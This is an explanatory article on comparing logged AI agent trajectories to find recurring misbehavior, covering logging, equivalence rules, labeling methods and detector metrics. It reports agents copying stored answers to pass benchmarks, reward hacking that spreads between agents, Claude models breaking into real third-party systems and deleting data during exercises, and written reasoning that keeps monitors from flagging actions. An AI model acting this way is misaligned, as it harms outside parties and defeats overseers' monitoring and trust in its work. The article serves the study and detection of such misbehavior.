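# Comparing agent trajectories rather than prompts to recognize recurring misbehavior

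## What an agent trajectory is and why it is compared

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The model reads the task, requests an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and requests the next action, until it stops. Each action, together with its arguments and result, is a tool call. A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a framework (many researchers say "harness" or "scaffold") to carry out its requests and return the results. The framework also supplies the agent's tools, memory and workflow. A trajectory is the ordered record of one agent run. It contains the tool calls and, if it was logged, the text the model wrote along the way.

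Agents sometimes misbehave by doing something nobody authorized or something that defeats the purpose of their task. Whoever discovers one such run will want to know whether other runs contain the same misbehavior. Researchers have begun to check by comparing records of what the agents did, rather than by the easier method of searching for the same prompt or words. The difficulty is representing these records so that two instances of the same misbehavior match even when the prompts, wording and commands differ.

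In this short, invented example of a trajectory, a user asks an agent to fix a program that reads dates and to write the fix itself.

| Step | Model's text | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll run the tests first." | run command: `pytest test_dates.py` | 1 failed, 11 passed |
| 2 | "The time zone gets lost." | read file: `dates.py` | 140 lines of code |
| 3 | "Let me check the history." | run command: `git log --all` | 9 saved versions, one titled "Fix time zone bug" |
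| 4 | (none) | run command: `git show 4e1c7a` | the finished repair |
| 5 | "Applying the fix." | write file: `dates.py` | saved |
| 6 | "Checking." | run command: `pytest test_dates.py` | 12 passed |

The agent found someone else's repair in the project's stored history and copied it instead of writing its own. None of the model's text mentions this, and step 3 looks harmless on its own because programmers often read a project's history. A reader can recognize the misbehavior only by reading steps 4 and 5 together and knowing what the user asked for.

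Researchers differ on how much of such a record counts as the trajectory. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}, where I is the instruction and each step has a thought r, an action a and an observation o, which correspond to the last three columns of the table. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a list of calls, each a tool name with its arguments, followed by the model's final answer. The narrower definition leaves out the result of step 4, which is the only direct proof that the agent could see the finished repair.

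### What logs hold and what they omit

How much of a run is recorded depends on who set up the logging. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an interaction log, which holds the prompts and answers a person could see, from a runtime trace, which holds each tool call with its arguments and result. An investigator with only the interaction log would see the request to repair the date program and the agent's report of success, but not the tool calls in between.

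Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built an experimental framework that records the full text assembled for the model before every call, all tool definitions and tool calls, every change to the agent's files, and each stored memory that the framework selected and inserted. Ordinary logging can record much less. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for software logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the model's name and any error where they apply and recommends token counts, but makes prompts, model messages and tool definitions "Opt-In", with a warning that the messages are likely to contain personal data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists tool execution and retrieval as separate operations that a developer can log. Two companies can therefore both follow the standard while only one keeps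 enough to compare trajectories.

Even a full log of tool calls has gaps. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that a framework can add a stored memory to the model's context without any tool call. The log also stops at the tool's reply, so if a command starts a program on somebody else's machine, the log records the command and the reply but may not show any damage the program does.

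Trajectories are often hard to read. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes them as long, free-form text for which researchers do not yet share a vocabulary. Its analysis starts by splitting each turn into observation, thought and action, much as Liu and colleagues do.

### Why the prompt is a poor key

One prompt can produce many different runs. Yagubyan gave six models 19 small office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so every difference came from the model. Depending on the model, ten runs of one task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, runs of the same task scored 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments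 passed to them. Their final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

These tasks were short, most needing two or three calls, and longer runs presumably have more room to diverge. Even without randomness in the model's choice of words, small differences in what the tools return can send two runs down different paths, according to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026). Yagubyan's results are still somewhat encouraging for comparing runs, because the order of the tools was considerably more repeatable than the wording.

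Different prompts can also lead to the same misbehavior. The invented log above follows a real pattern that *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports on two coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix a known bug in a program. In Commit0, it must rewrite code that the benchmark's designers have removed. On both, agents found the original code in the project's history and copied it. After Commit0's maintainers deleted the history, the scores of five models fell, with MiniMax-M2.5 dropping from 50.0% to 18.8%. A search for one benchmark's prompt would have missed the copying on the other.

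### Misbehavior that recurs

Four incidents from 2026 show how different a recurring fault can look each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes seven runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. All seven were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had made it available.

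Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security vendor's database. An internal research model lost its practice target partway through its run, broke into the systems of unrelated third parties, and stopped after it recognized the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records. It did this in four runs, which Anthropic describes as "largely similar". An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up when its target became unreachable, could not, and then entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

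Anthropic attributes this behavior to biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. But the models described their situations very differently. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was a simulation, and the research model wrote of a sealed replica. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real but part of the exercise, and the Opus 4.6 version never called anything simulated. Someone who read the Mythos 5 log and then searched the others for mentions of simulations would have missed five of the seven runs.

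A model's written reasoning can also keep a monitor from flagging its actions. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, a language model that reads logs after the fact, over the Mythos 5 run, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When Mythos 5's reasoning was removed, leaving user messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. Ignoring what the model writes would not always help, though. In the research model's run, the monitor reacted only to the passages in which the model wrote about the harm, and to none of the tool calls or results. Anthropic says this is because it is hard to tell from that transcript alone that any harm occurred.

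Anthropic tested whether the same thing would happen again by restarting the research model from the moment it had recognized the real company and letting it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. In simulated exercises built to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The account is Anthropic's own, though METR, an outside evaluator, has an agreement to investigate the same incidents.

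Misbehavior can also recur because agents learn it from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a file of one another's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the file was still empty. Once the file showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

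Labeling the cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The prompt did matter in these experiments. Vaid traced the high first-round rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. But the jump to 94% came from a file that agents opened during the run, which a trajectory records and a prompt does not. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing even where the idea came from someone else. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the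 experiments used one kind of programming problem. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Three tasks that need different data

People who say they want to "detect misbehavior in trajectories" may mean any of three things.

Anomaly detection flags runs that differ from normal ones. Its basic form needs a record of normal runs, preferably from the same kind of agent on the same kind of task, but no examples of misbehavior. Some researchers do use labeled examples. Liu and colleagues assembled 63,484 runs, half of them normal and half containing a fault they had inserted. They trained their detector on nine tenths of the runs and kept the rest for testing. The faults included pointless loops and continuing after the task was finished, which are unusual and wasteful but which most people wouldn't call misconduct.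 A worse problem arises when misconduct is common. If nearly every member of a team has copied an accepted cheat, a detector trained on that team's runs would learn to treat cheating as normal.

Finding new cases of a known type of misbehavior is a separate task. It requires confirmed examples, or at least a definition precise enough to apply, as well as legitimate runs that look similar, to estimate how often the search will raise false alarms. Vaid's definition covered code that names specific test inputs, breaks the rules by adjusting a value to pass a test, or modifies the test file. It treated a general formula that happened to fit the tests as legitimate. Signatures, which are patterns taken from known misbehavior and searched for in new trajectories, are used for this task.

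A language model acting as a judge can miss misbehavior that nobody has named yet. Zhong and colleagues showed such a judge an action in which an agent retrieved the answer from the project's history, and the judge called it "a routine investigation step". It classified the action as misconduct only after they gave it the report describing the problem. Discovering unnamed misbehavior does not require labels. Zhong and colleagues compare groups of runs, such as those of several models on one test, and have a person decide whether the differences are innocent. They measure success by how many actions that person has to read before reaching the first confirmed case.

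### Measuring a detector

The first two tasks have standard measures. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 trajectories, 50 of which are real cases of some misbehavior.

| | Real cases | Innocent runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 40 / 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags, here 199 / 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real cases, here 40 / 239, or about 17%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.28.

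AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random real case above a random innocent run, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It normally requires a graded score for each run. If the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", the table gives (0.80 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.89, a high value even though five out of six alarms are false.

The reason is that real cases are rare. If half of 10,000 runs were real cases, the same detector would flag 4,000 of them along with 100 innocent runs, for a precision of 98%. Precision measured in an experiment with a lot of cheating is therefore a poor guide to precision in a setting with little of it. Vaid's automatic detector had a precision of 0.78 in the first experiment and, after a revision, between 0.994 and 1.00 in the next six. To check it, separate language models read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the unflagged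 ones. Recall can't be estimated without checking a sample of unflagged runs, because any cases the detector missed are among them.

Real incidents can be extremely rare. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents across six runs after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would also have flagged about 1,400 runs that contained no incident. The July review missed the Opus 4.6 incident because the search that collected the runs left out a batch with internet access.

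Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (a little under 2%) that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

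## When two runs show the same misbehavior

Two trajectories almost always differ somewhere, so whether they match depends on which differences count. Behavioral equivalence is a stated rule for when two trajectories count as the same behavior. Ideally, the rule is an equivalence relation, written a ~ b, which means that every trajectory matches itself; if a matches b, then b matches a; and if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. Such a rule sorts all trajectories into separate classes, each containing runs that count as the same behavior.

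Similarity scores usually aren't transitive. Suppose a program treats two runs as the same if they are at least 90% similar. Run 1 may be 90% similar to run 2, and run 2 to run 3, while runs 1 and 3 are only 80% similar. Methods that score similarity therefore only approximate an equivalence relation, and their groups depend on the chosen cutoff.

To compare trajectories, a program first extracts something from each, such as its list of tool names. This is the trajectory's representation, written f(a). It faces two demands:

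- Invariance: if a ~ b, then f(a) = f(b). Equivalent runs match.
- Discrimination: if f(a) = f(b), then a ~ b. Runs that are not equivalent don't match.

Invariance and discrimination are each trivial to achieve alone. A representation that is identical for every run is perfectly invariant, and one that keeps the whole log is perfectly discriminating. Poor invariance lowers a detector's recall, and poor discrimination raises its false-positive rate.

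Computer scientists have for decades compared rules for deciding when two systems behave the same. This work belongs to concurrency theory, the study of systems that do several things at once. In *Comparative concurrency semantics and refinement of actions*, Van Glabbeek (1996) argues that the field should find out which equivalence suits which application rather than look for a "true" one. Likewise, the right rule for deciding whether two runs show the same misbehavior depends on what the investigator wants to find.

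### Four runs and seven rules

In this invented example, a coding agent must write a route-finding function itself and save it in `route.py`. The reference answer has been removed from the current files but is still in the version history. In runs A, B and C, the agent copies it. In run D, a user asks the agent to find out who introduced a bug in the old function and write a short report, which is legitimate work. The command `git log` lists the saved versions, and `git show` prints one of them with its author's name.

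| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run command: `git log` | list versions | run command: `git log` | run command: `git log` |
| 2 | run command: `git show 7c2f` | open version: `7c2f` | read file: `README.md` | run command: `git show 7c2f` |
| 3 | write file: `route.py` | apply patch: `route.py` | run command: `git show 7c2f` | write file: `report.md` |
| 4 | | | read file: `style.md` | |
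| 5 | | | write file: `route.py` | |

A good rule would match A with B and C but not with D. The next table gives the result under each of seven rules.

| Rule | What it ignores | A matches B? | A matches C? | A matches D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Identical tool sequence | Wording, arguments and results | No | No | Yes |
| Same up to reordering | Also the order of independent steps | No | No | Yes |
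| Same up to steps without effect | Also steps that somebody considers irrelevant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same flow of data | Which tools moved the data, and unrelated steps | Yes | Yes | Depends on the labels |
| Same effect on the world | How the effect came about | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same underlying cause | Everything except why the agent went wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

The first four rules are ordered from strict to loose, and each matches everything the one above it matches. The last three are looser in most respects, but they use different criteria, so they can separate D from A where stricter rules cannot.

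### Comparing the steps themselves

A rule that requires identical text won't work for agents, because Yagubyan's repeated runs rarely used the same words. A rule could instead require the same sequence of tool names, which Yagubyan calls the "structural layer". Runs A and D both have the sequence "run command, run command, write file". Run B shares no tools with A, and run C has two extra steps. This rule therefore misses both repeats of the misbehavior and matches A only with D, the innocent run. Comparing arguments as well would separate D from A, because D writes to a different file, but it still wouldn't match B or C with A.

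Partial credit does not fix this. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses a measure that ignores order and repetition, dividing the number of action types two runs share by the number that appear in either. If each tool in the table counts as an action type, A and D score 1, A and C score 2/3, and A and B score 0. The measure does well at predicting whether an agent has succeeded based on how much repeated runs agree, which is its intended use. But those runs all have the same tools available, so a case like B rarely arises.

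The order of steps sometimes doesn't matter, as when an agent reads two files before using either. Mazurkiewicz's *Introduction to Trace Theory* gives an exact rule for this. Someone first specifies which pairs of steps depend on each other, and all other pairs are independent. Two sequences are equivalent if swapping neighboring independent steps can turn one into the other. In one of his examples, the steps are a, b and c, and only b and c are independent of each other. The sequence abbca is then equivalent only to abcba and acbba, because c can move past b but neither can move past a. Mazurkiewicz calls each class of equivalent sequences a trace.

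In run C, the two file reads are independent of the other steps, so swapping could move them to the end. But swapping never deletes a step, so C would still have five steps where A has three. Independence is also hard to define for an agent, because the model receives each result before it generates its next call, and even the README could have influenced what followed. The rule becomes usable if independence refers only to the tools, so that two calls are independent when swapping them would change neither their results nor any file.

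Runs A and C match only if the comparison ignores irrelevant reads. Concurrency theorists call a hidden action a silent step, and van Glabbeek and Weijland's *Branching Time and Abstraction* describes hiding actions that are "not observable, or not interesting for any other reason". The hard part is choosing which steps to hide. A program could drop every step that changes nothing, which would remove the read of the README. But it would also remove `git log` and `git show`, leaving only the write to `route.py` in run A, and an honest run could look the same. To hide the read of the README but keep the read of the old solution, somebody must already know what the misbehavior consists of.

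Hidden steps can also affect later behavior. Van Glabbeek and Weijland discuss processes that can silently move from a state where two actions are possible to one where only one of them remains. An agent does something similar when it reads a policy forbidding some tool. Reading the policy changes no files, but the agent may behave differently afterward.

### Comparing where the data went

Farzan and Mathur (2026), in *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring*, study a looser rule for programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. Under this rule, called reads-from equivalence, two executions match if they contain the same events, each thread's events occur in the same order, and each read gets its value from the same write in both.

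Suppose two threads use the same scratch file, and each writes a note and immediately reads it back. Whichever thread goes first, each reads its own note, so the two orders are equivalent. But they count as different under Mazurkiewicz's rule, because two writes to the same file are not independent and so cannot be swapped.

The looseness of reads-from equivalence makes it harder to check. A monitor might need to determine whether two events could have happened in the opposite order in some equivalent execution, and no program can do this in a single pass over the log with a fixed amount of memory. That is a problem for checking long agent logs as they arrive. Farzan and Mathur allow only reorderings that split the execution into k + 1 subsequences and join these end to end. For any fixed k, a fixed amount of memory is then enough. Larger values of k allow more reorderings and come closer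 to full reads-from equivalence.

Reads-from equivalence still requires the same events, so run B would not match. A version for agents would have to record only where information came from and where it went. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that takes a similar approach. It turns a chronological log into a graph of tool calls and the data items they use or produce, then aligns the recurring tools, items and dependencies of several runs.

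In runs A, B and C, the text of an old version flows into `route.py`. In run D, information from that same version flows into `report.md`. If the graph's only labels are "version history" and "file", all four runs match. The labels have to be this general for the rule to cover copying in other projects, where the files have different names. Labels such as "reference answer" and "file the agent must write itself" would exclude D, but whoever assigns them has to know the task. Even those labels might not be enough if D's user had asked the agent to restore the old function, because D's calls could then be identical to A's, with only the user's authorization differing.

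### Comparing effects

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) defines an execution trace as a pair (T, Σ). T is the sequence of tool calls and their results, and Σ = (σ₀, …, σₘ) lists the states of the agent's environment, from before the first call to after the last. A rule about effects compares only the states. Runs A, B and C end with the reference function in `route.py`, whereas D ends with a report, so this rule gives the right result for all four.

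It fails on a fifth run, in which an honest agent works out the function for itself. If the effect being compared is that `route.py` passes its tests, the honest run matches A. If the effect is the exact text of the file, the honest run probably doesn't match, but neither does the run of a copying agent that renames a few variables.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether a language model can judge if two runs reach the same task-relevant outcome. The model reads both full trajectories but doesn't see the hidden task instructions or the score. On 1,365 pairs where the final state of a database determined the correct answer, its precision was 0.88 and its recall was 0.93. A larger model gave the same answer on 91% of pairs. So a model can make this judgment fairly reliably when outcomes are this concrete, but the pairs came from ordinary tool-use tasks in which nobody was trying to hide an outcome.

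Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, define a similar rule for parts of a run. They want agents to produce less text, so they replace frequently repeated stretches of output, or segments, with single learned symbols called latent actions. Two segments a and a′ are transition-equivalent if, for any preceding history h,

T(h ∘ a) ≈ T(h ∘ a′).

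Here h ∘ a means the history h followed by the segment a, T stands for the transitions that the agent and its environment then make, and ≈ means "has the same task outcomes as".

Nobody can check every possible history, so Huang, Zeng and colleagues measure how predictable the next word is after a segment s:

H(s) = −Σ p(w | s) log₂ p(w | s),

where p(w | s) is how often word w follows s. A low value means that much the same thing follows every time. That is a weak stand-in for the definition, because H looks at one segment at a time. Two segments can both have predictable continuations and still do different things. Each segment that passes the filter gets its own symbol, so the method never has to establish that two differently worded segments are equivalent. The filter also has to be strict. In one of their examples, an agent searches for the next British prime minister after Arthur Balfour.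 If the permitted value of H is too high, a symbol can replace the query itself, and the search breaks.

The definition is useful for comparing Run B's "open version" call with `git show 7c2f`. Both retrieve the same old solution whatever happened earlier, so they are plausibly transition-equivalent. But A and D contain the same `git show` command, which is part of a misdeed in A and ordinary work in D because of the earlier history, including the user's request. The phrase "for any preceding history" is meant to exclude that history from the comparison.

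### Comparing causes

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's failure from the explanation for it. It starts with runs that fail an automatic check. A language model then proposes an explanation e = (b, ℓ, τ, δ), where b is the wrong or omitted action, ℓ the point in the task where it occurs, τ the condition that triggers it, and δ the action that would correct it.

A report can be missing because the computation was difficult or because the agent finished the computation and stopped before saving. An agent that analyzes data but never exports the CSV file makes the same error as one that queries a database but never exports the JSON file. If an agent tries to save its file and the write fails, the file is also missing, but the error is different.

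An explanation like this is only a hypothesis, so Huang, Ma and colleagues test it. They build new tasks that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format, and then run the same agent on them. If there are at least three such tasks, they attribute the error to the agent's behavior when it recurs in two thirds or more of them, and to the original task when it never recurs. Anything in between counts as weak evidence. They then group failures with similar explanations and write descriptions of the shared errors. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

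For runs A, B and C, the wrong action is copying the stored answer, the trigger is having access to it, and the correction is to write the function without it. Run D and the honest fifth run contain nothing to correct. This is the only one of the seven rules that gets all five runs right. It can also connect runs with very different effects, as Anthropic's explanation of its cybersecurity incidents did.

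The drawback is that a log records actions, and somebody has to infer the cause from them. How broadly they state the cause affects which runs match. "Copies a stored answer" fits runs A to C, whereas "takes the easiest route to a passing test" would also cover an agent that edits the tests. ProbeAgent would probably never examine runs A to C, because their copied solutions pass the check it uses to find failures.

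### Comparing agents instead of runs

All seven rules compare one run with another. Concurrency theory more often compares whole systems by everything they could do. That comparison is relevant when, for example, a developer wants to know whether an updated agent still behaves like the old one. For a basic class of systems that take one step at a time, van Glabbeek arranges twelve equivalences in a spectrum, from trace equivalence, which treats the most systems as the same, to bisimulation, which treats the fewest as the same.

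Two systems are trace equivalent if they can produce the same set of action sequences. Bisimulation also considers when a system's choices rule out later actions. It requires pairing the states of the two systems, starting with their initial states. Whenever either system can take a step from a paired state, the other must be able to take a step with the same name from the matching state, and the two resulting states must also be paired.

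One of van Glabbeek's examples shows that two agents can be trace equivalent without being bisimilar. Let a mean "list the versions", b "open the old solution", c "copy it" and d "tell the user about it". The first agent, abc + abd, chooses between copying and telling when it lists the versions. The second, a(bc + bd), chooses when it opens the old solution. Both can produce abc and abd, so they are trace equivalent. They are not bisimilar because, after a, the first agent may be in a state where only c can follow b, while in the second either c or d can still follow b.

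Complete logs reduced to these four labels would not reveal the difference, however many were collected, but restarting the agents partway through would. Restarted repeatedly from a state saved after step a, the early-deciding agent would either always copy or never copy, depending on the state, while the late-deciding agent would sometimes copy whichever state was used. A warning given at that point could therefore come too late for the first agent but in time for the second. Van Glabbeek reports the objection that testing for bisimulation requires unrealistic powers, such as duplicating a system mid-run and exploring every branch. Duplication is much easier with software agents, and Anthropic ran a limited test of this kind when it replayed its research model from one recorded moment.

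Van Glabbeek also proves that all the equivalences in the spectrum coincide for deterministic systems, in which a given action from a given state always leads to the same next state. Agents are rarely deterministic once a program has reduced their steps to labels, because a model can have many different intentions after the same labeled step, such as "open the old solution".

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* turns bisimulation into a graded score for a single agent. It takes two independent runs from the same starting state and compares their actions at each step t. The difference dₜ is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. The score is the expected value of

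Σ γᵗ dₜ,

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Rewording costs nothing, which is the invariance that run B needs. But the score pairs actions by position, so it would compare A's `git show` with C's reading of the README and count a difference that does not matter. It also measures only consistency, and an agent that copied the answer in the same way every time would get a perfect 0.

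### Omissions, split misdeeds and shared outcomes

Some misbehavior consists of leaving out a required step. Suppose an agent must check that a customer has consented to advertising before emailing them. Two runs send the same email, but only one performs the check. The check changes nothing, so a rule that drops steps without effect could make the two runs identical, and a rule that compares only effects would too. The tool sequences differ, but a search for a known pattern of bad actions finds nothing, because the email is wrong only when the check is missing.

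The investigator needs a statement of the required step. *AgentLTL* (2026) lets developers write such requirements in terms of tool calls and their arguments, and a program checks the ordered record against them. It illustrates the need with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The runs had identical prompts and final answers but different sequences of calls. A rule about causes can also handle omissions, because in ProbeAgent's explanations b can be an action the agent failed to take.

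Misbehavior can also be spread over several runs. For example, one run might open the old solution and save it in `notes.md`, and the next day another run might read `notes.md` and write `route.py`. The first looks like note-taking and the second like an agent using its notes. Neither run alone shows the old solution moving from the version history to `route.py`, so somebody has to join the logs before comparing them with run A. One way to do this, suggested by reads-from equivalence, is to treat each run as a thread and link the second run's read to the first run's write. The joined record then has the same flow of data as run A. This works only if both logs exist and the second run reads the notes through a tool call.

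Runs with the same outcome but different causes are the hardest to classify, because people can reasonably want different answers. Suppose two agents each delete a company's customer records. One followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and the other mistook the live database for a test copy. Whoever has to restore the records will want the runs grouped by effect, so they can find both. The developers who have to prevent another deletion will want them separated by cause, because teaching an agent to distrust web pages won't help it recognize a live database.

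## Turning logged steps into comparable events

Several of the rules above compare steps such as "open the old solution", but a log contains commands such as `git log -p src/routing/route.py`, which prints every saved change to a file. Most of that command is a file path specific to one project. The command `git log -p lib/dates/parse.py` does the same thing in another project, while `cat src/routing/route.py` prints the current version of the first file. If a program split each command at the spaces and slashes, then divided the number of pieces two commands share by the number that appear in either, the two history commands would score 3/9, or 0.33. The two commands from the same project would score 3/7, or 0.43, so the program would match the wrong pair.

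Logged steps are also harder to compare across frameworks, because each framework has its own tool names and log format. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 64,380 runs of coding agents from 43 frameworks. Reading the logs required 45 parsers, which are programs that split a log into separate steps.

The usual remedy is to replace each step with an event label, a category that differently worded steps can share. Here are four ways to label the same three lines of an invented log. As before, the agent must write `route.py` itself, and the project's history contains the reference answer.

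| Log line | Fixed rules | Rules that use context | Taxonomy applied by a model | Description written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run command: `git log -p route.py` | utility | exploration | retrieval | coder views history of route file; old solution shown |
| run command: `cat graph.py` | exploration | exploration | retrieval | coder reads graph file; code shown |
| read file: `test_route.py`, after editing `route.py` | exploration | verification | retrieval or evaluating | coder reads route tests; tests shown |

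The labels in the two rule columns follow from published rules. A model would choose the labels in the last two columns, so the ones shown are only plausible answers.

### Fixed rules

Ma and colleagues' program classifies each step by its command or tool name alone. It checks the name against 184 patterns, 97 for tool calls and 87 for shell command names, and assigns one of six categories. Searching and reading count as exploration, whether the agent uses the `grep` command or a framework's own search tool. Editing counts as modification, running tests as test, and moving between folders as navigation. Utility covers `git`, the package installer `pip` and submitting the answer, and anything else is labeled unknown.

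To check the program, Ma and colleagues labeled 500 steps from five of the frameworks by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two labelers agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The program scored above 0.85.

Rules like these take little compute and give the same answer every time. They remove differences in naming, but not differences in how frameworks organize the work. When Ma and colleagues held the model fixed, the framework explained between 17% and 90% of the variation in what agents did, depending on the model and the measure. Behavior with the same label can accompany success in one framework and failure in another.

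### Rules that use context

A command's purpose can depend on what the agent has already done. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) built a labeler that uses this context to classify a coding agent's steps as exploration, implementation, verification, or orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning. Agents do so much through the terminal that labeling by tool alone would put 70–80% of steps in one category.

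The labeler therefore tracks which source files the agent has edited. Opening `test_route.py` counts as exploration before the agent's first edit and as verification after it, because the agent is then probably checking its work. Commands such as `grep`, `cat` and `git log` always count as exploration because they read the code without testing it.

Taken literally, these rules treat two ways of reading the same file differently. After an edit, opening the tests with the file-reading tool counts as verification, but printing them with `cat` counts as exploration. An agent that usually reads files through the terminal would therefore appear to check its work less often.

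Sahoo and colleagues asked five software engineers and two language models to label 200 steps. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which handles more than two labelers), was 0.933. They reached a consensus on 192 of the steps, and the program matched it on 93.8% of those. The eight steps without a consensus were presumably the hardest, so excluding them slightly inflates the program's score.

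The program's errors were mostly on files that agents read after an edit, the case the context rules are meant to handle. Sahoo and colleagues describe these errors as verification steps mislabeled as exploration, but their scores for each label imply the reverse. The program mislabeled eight of the 108 steps that the annotators called exploration and only one of the 55 they called verification. If the scores are right, the program overcounts verification steps, which could hide an agent that skipped a required check.

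The study also shows that such figures provide little information about rare steps. Annotators agreed on whether a step was implementation in more than 99% of cases, but kappa for that label was only 0.713 because the sample contained just eight implementation steps. Steps that matter to an investigation of misbehavior may be rarer still, and a sample of 200 ordinary steps might contain none.

### Labels written by a model

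In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a language model's labels to find which step caused a team of agents to fail. They adapt spectrum analysis, a debugging technique that runs a program many times and looks for parts that are active mainly when it fails. They rerun the failed task 20 times, and a model turns each log into triples of agent, action and resulting state. The model then groups each agent's triples by meaning, and one representative replaces all the triples in its group.

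The grouping matters because the method counts how many runs contain each event. In one of their examples, an agent searches the web with a poor query and gets the wrong results. It makes the same mistake in several reruns, with slightly different punctuation and word order. Their score builds on this standard formula:

S = ½ × (f / F + f / (f + s)),

where F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the event, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose 12 of the 21 runs fail, and the poor search occurs in nine of them and in one successful run. It scores ½ × (9/12 + 9/10), or 0.83. A harmless step that occurs in every run, such as making a plan, scores 0.79.

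Now suppose the model treats three wordings of the poor search as three events, each found in three failed runs. None can score above 0.63, so the harmless planning step ranks above the real cause. Merging too much can also hide the cause. If good and poor searches both become "search the web", and every run contains one or the other, the event scores 0.79 and is no more suspicious than planning.

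Ge and colleagues add corrections for how often agents act and repeat themselves. On 184 failures, their method picked the right action 29.35% of the time. The best language-model judge they compared it with was right 19.68% of the time, even though it had seen the correct answers to the tasks. An average analysis took about 105 minutes, nearly all of it for rerunning and labeling. They tested only the final verdicts, not the grouping, so it is unclear how many misses come from bad labels. The groups also come from reruns of a single task. Finding the same misbehavior in other tasks would require grouping steps across tasks, where the wording varies much more.

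Gao and colleagues instead give the model a fixed vocabulary built from 565 descriptions of agent behavior in 20 research papers. It has three levels: 10 actions (such as planning and retrieval), 46 sub-actions, and 120 narrow "leaf" categories. The model marks passages in the agent's thoughts and actions, labels each at all three levels, and quotes the exact words as evidence. It can propose a new label if none fits.

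Agreement, again measured by kappa, depends on the level:

| Labelers | 10 actions | 46 sub-actions | 120 leaf categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 90 passages | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Three models, 523 passages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| A person and a model, 36 passages | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |

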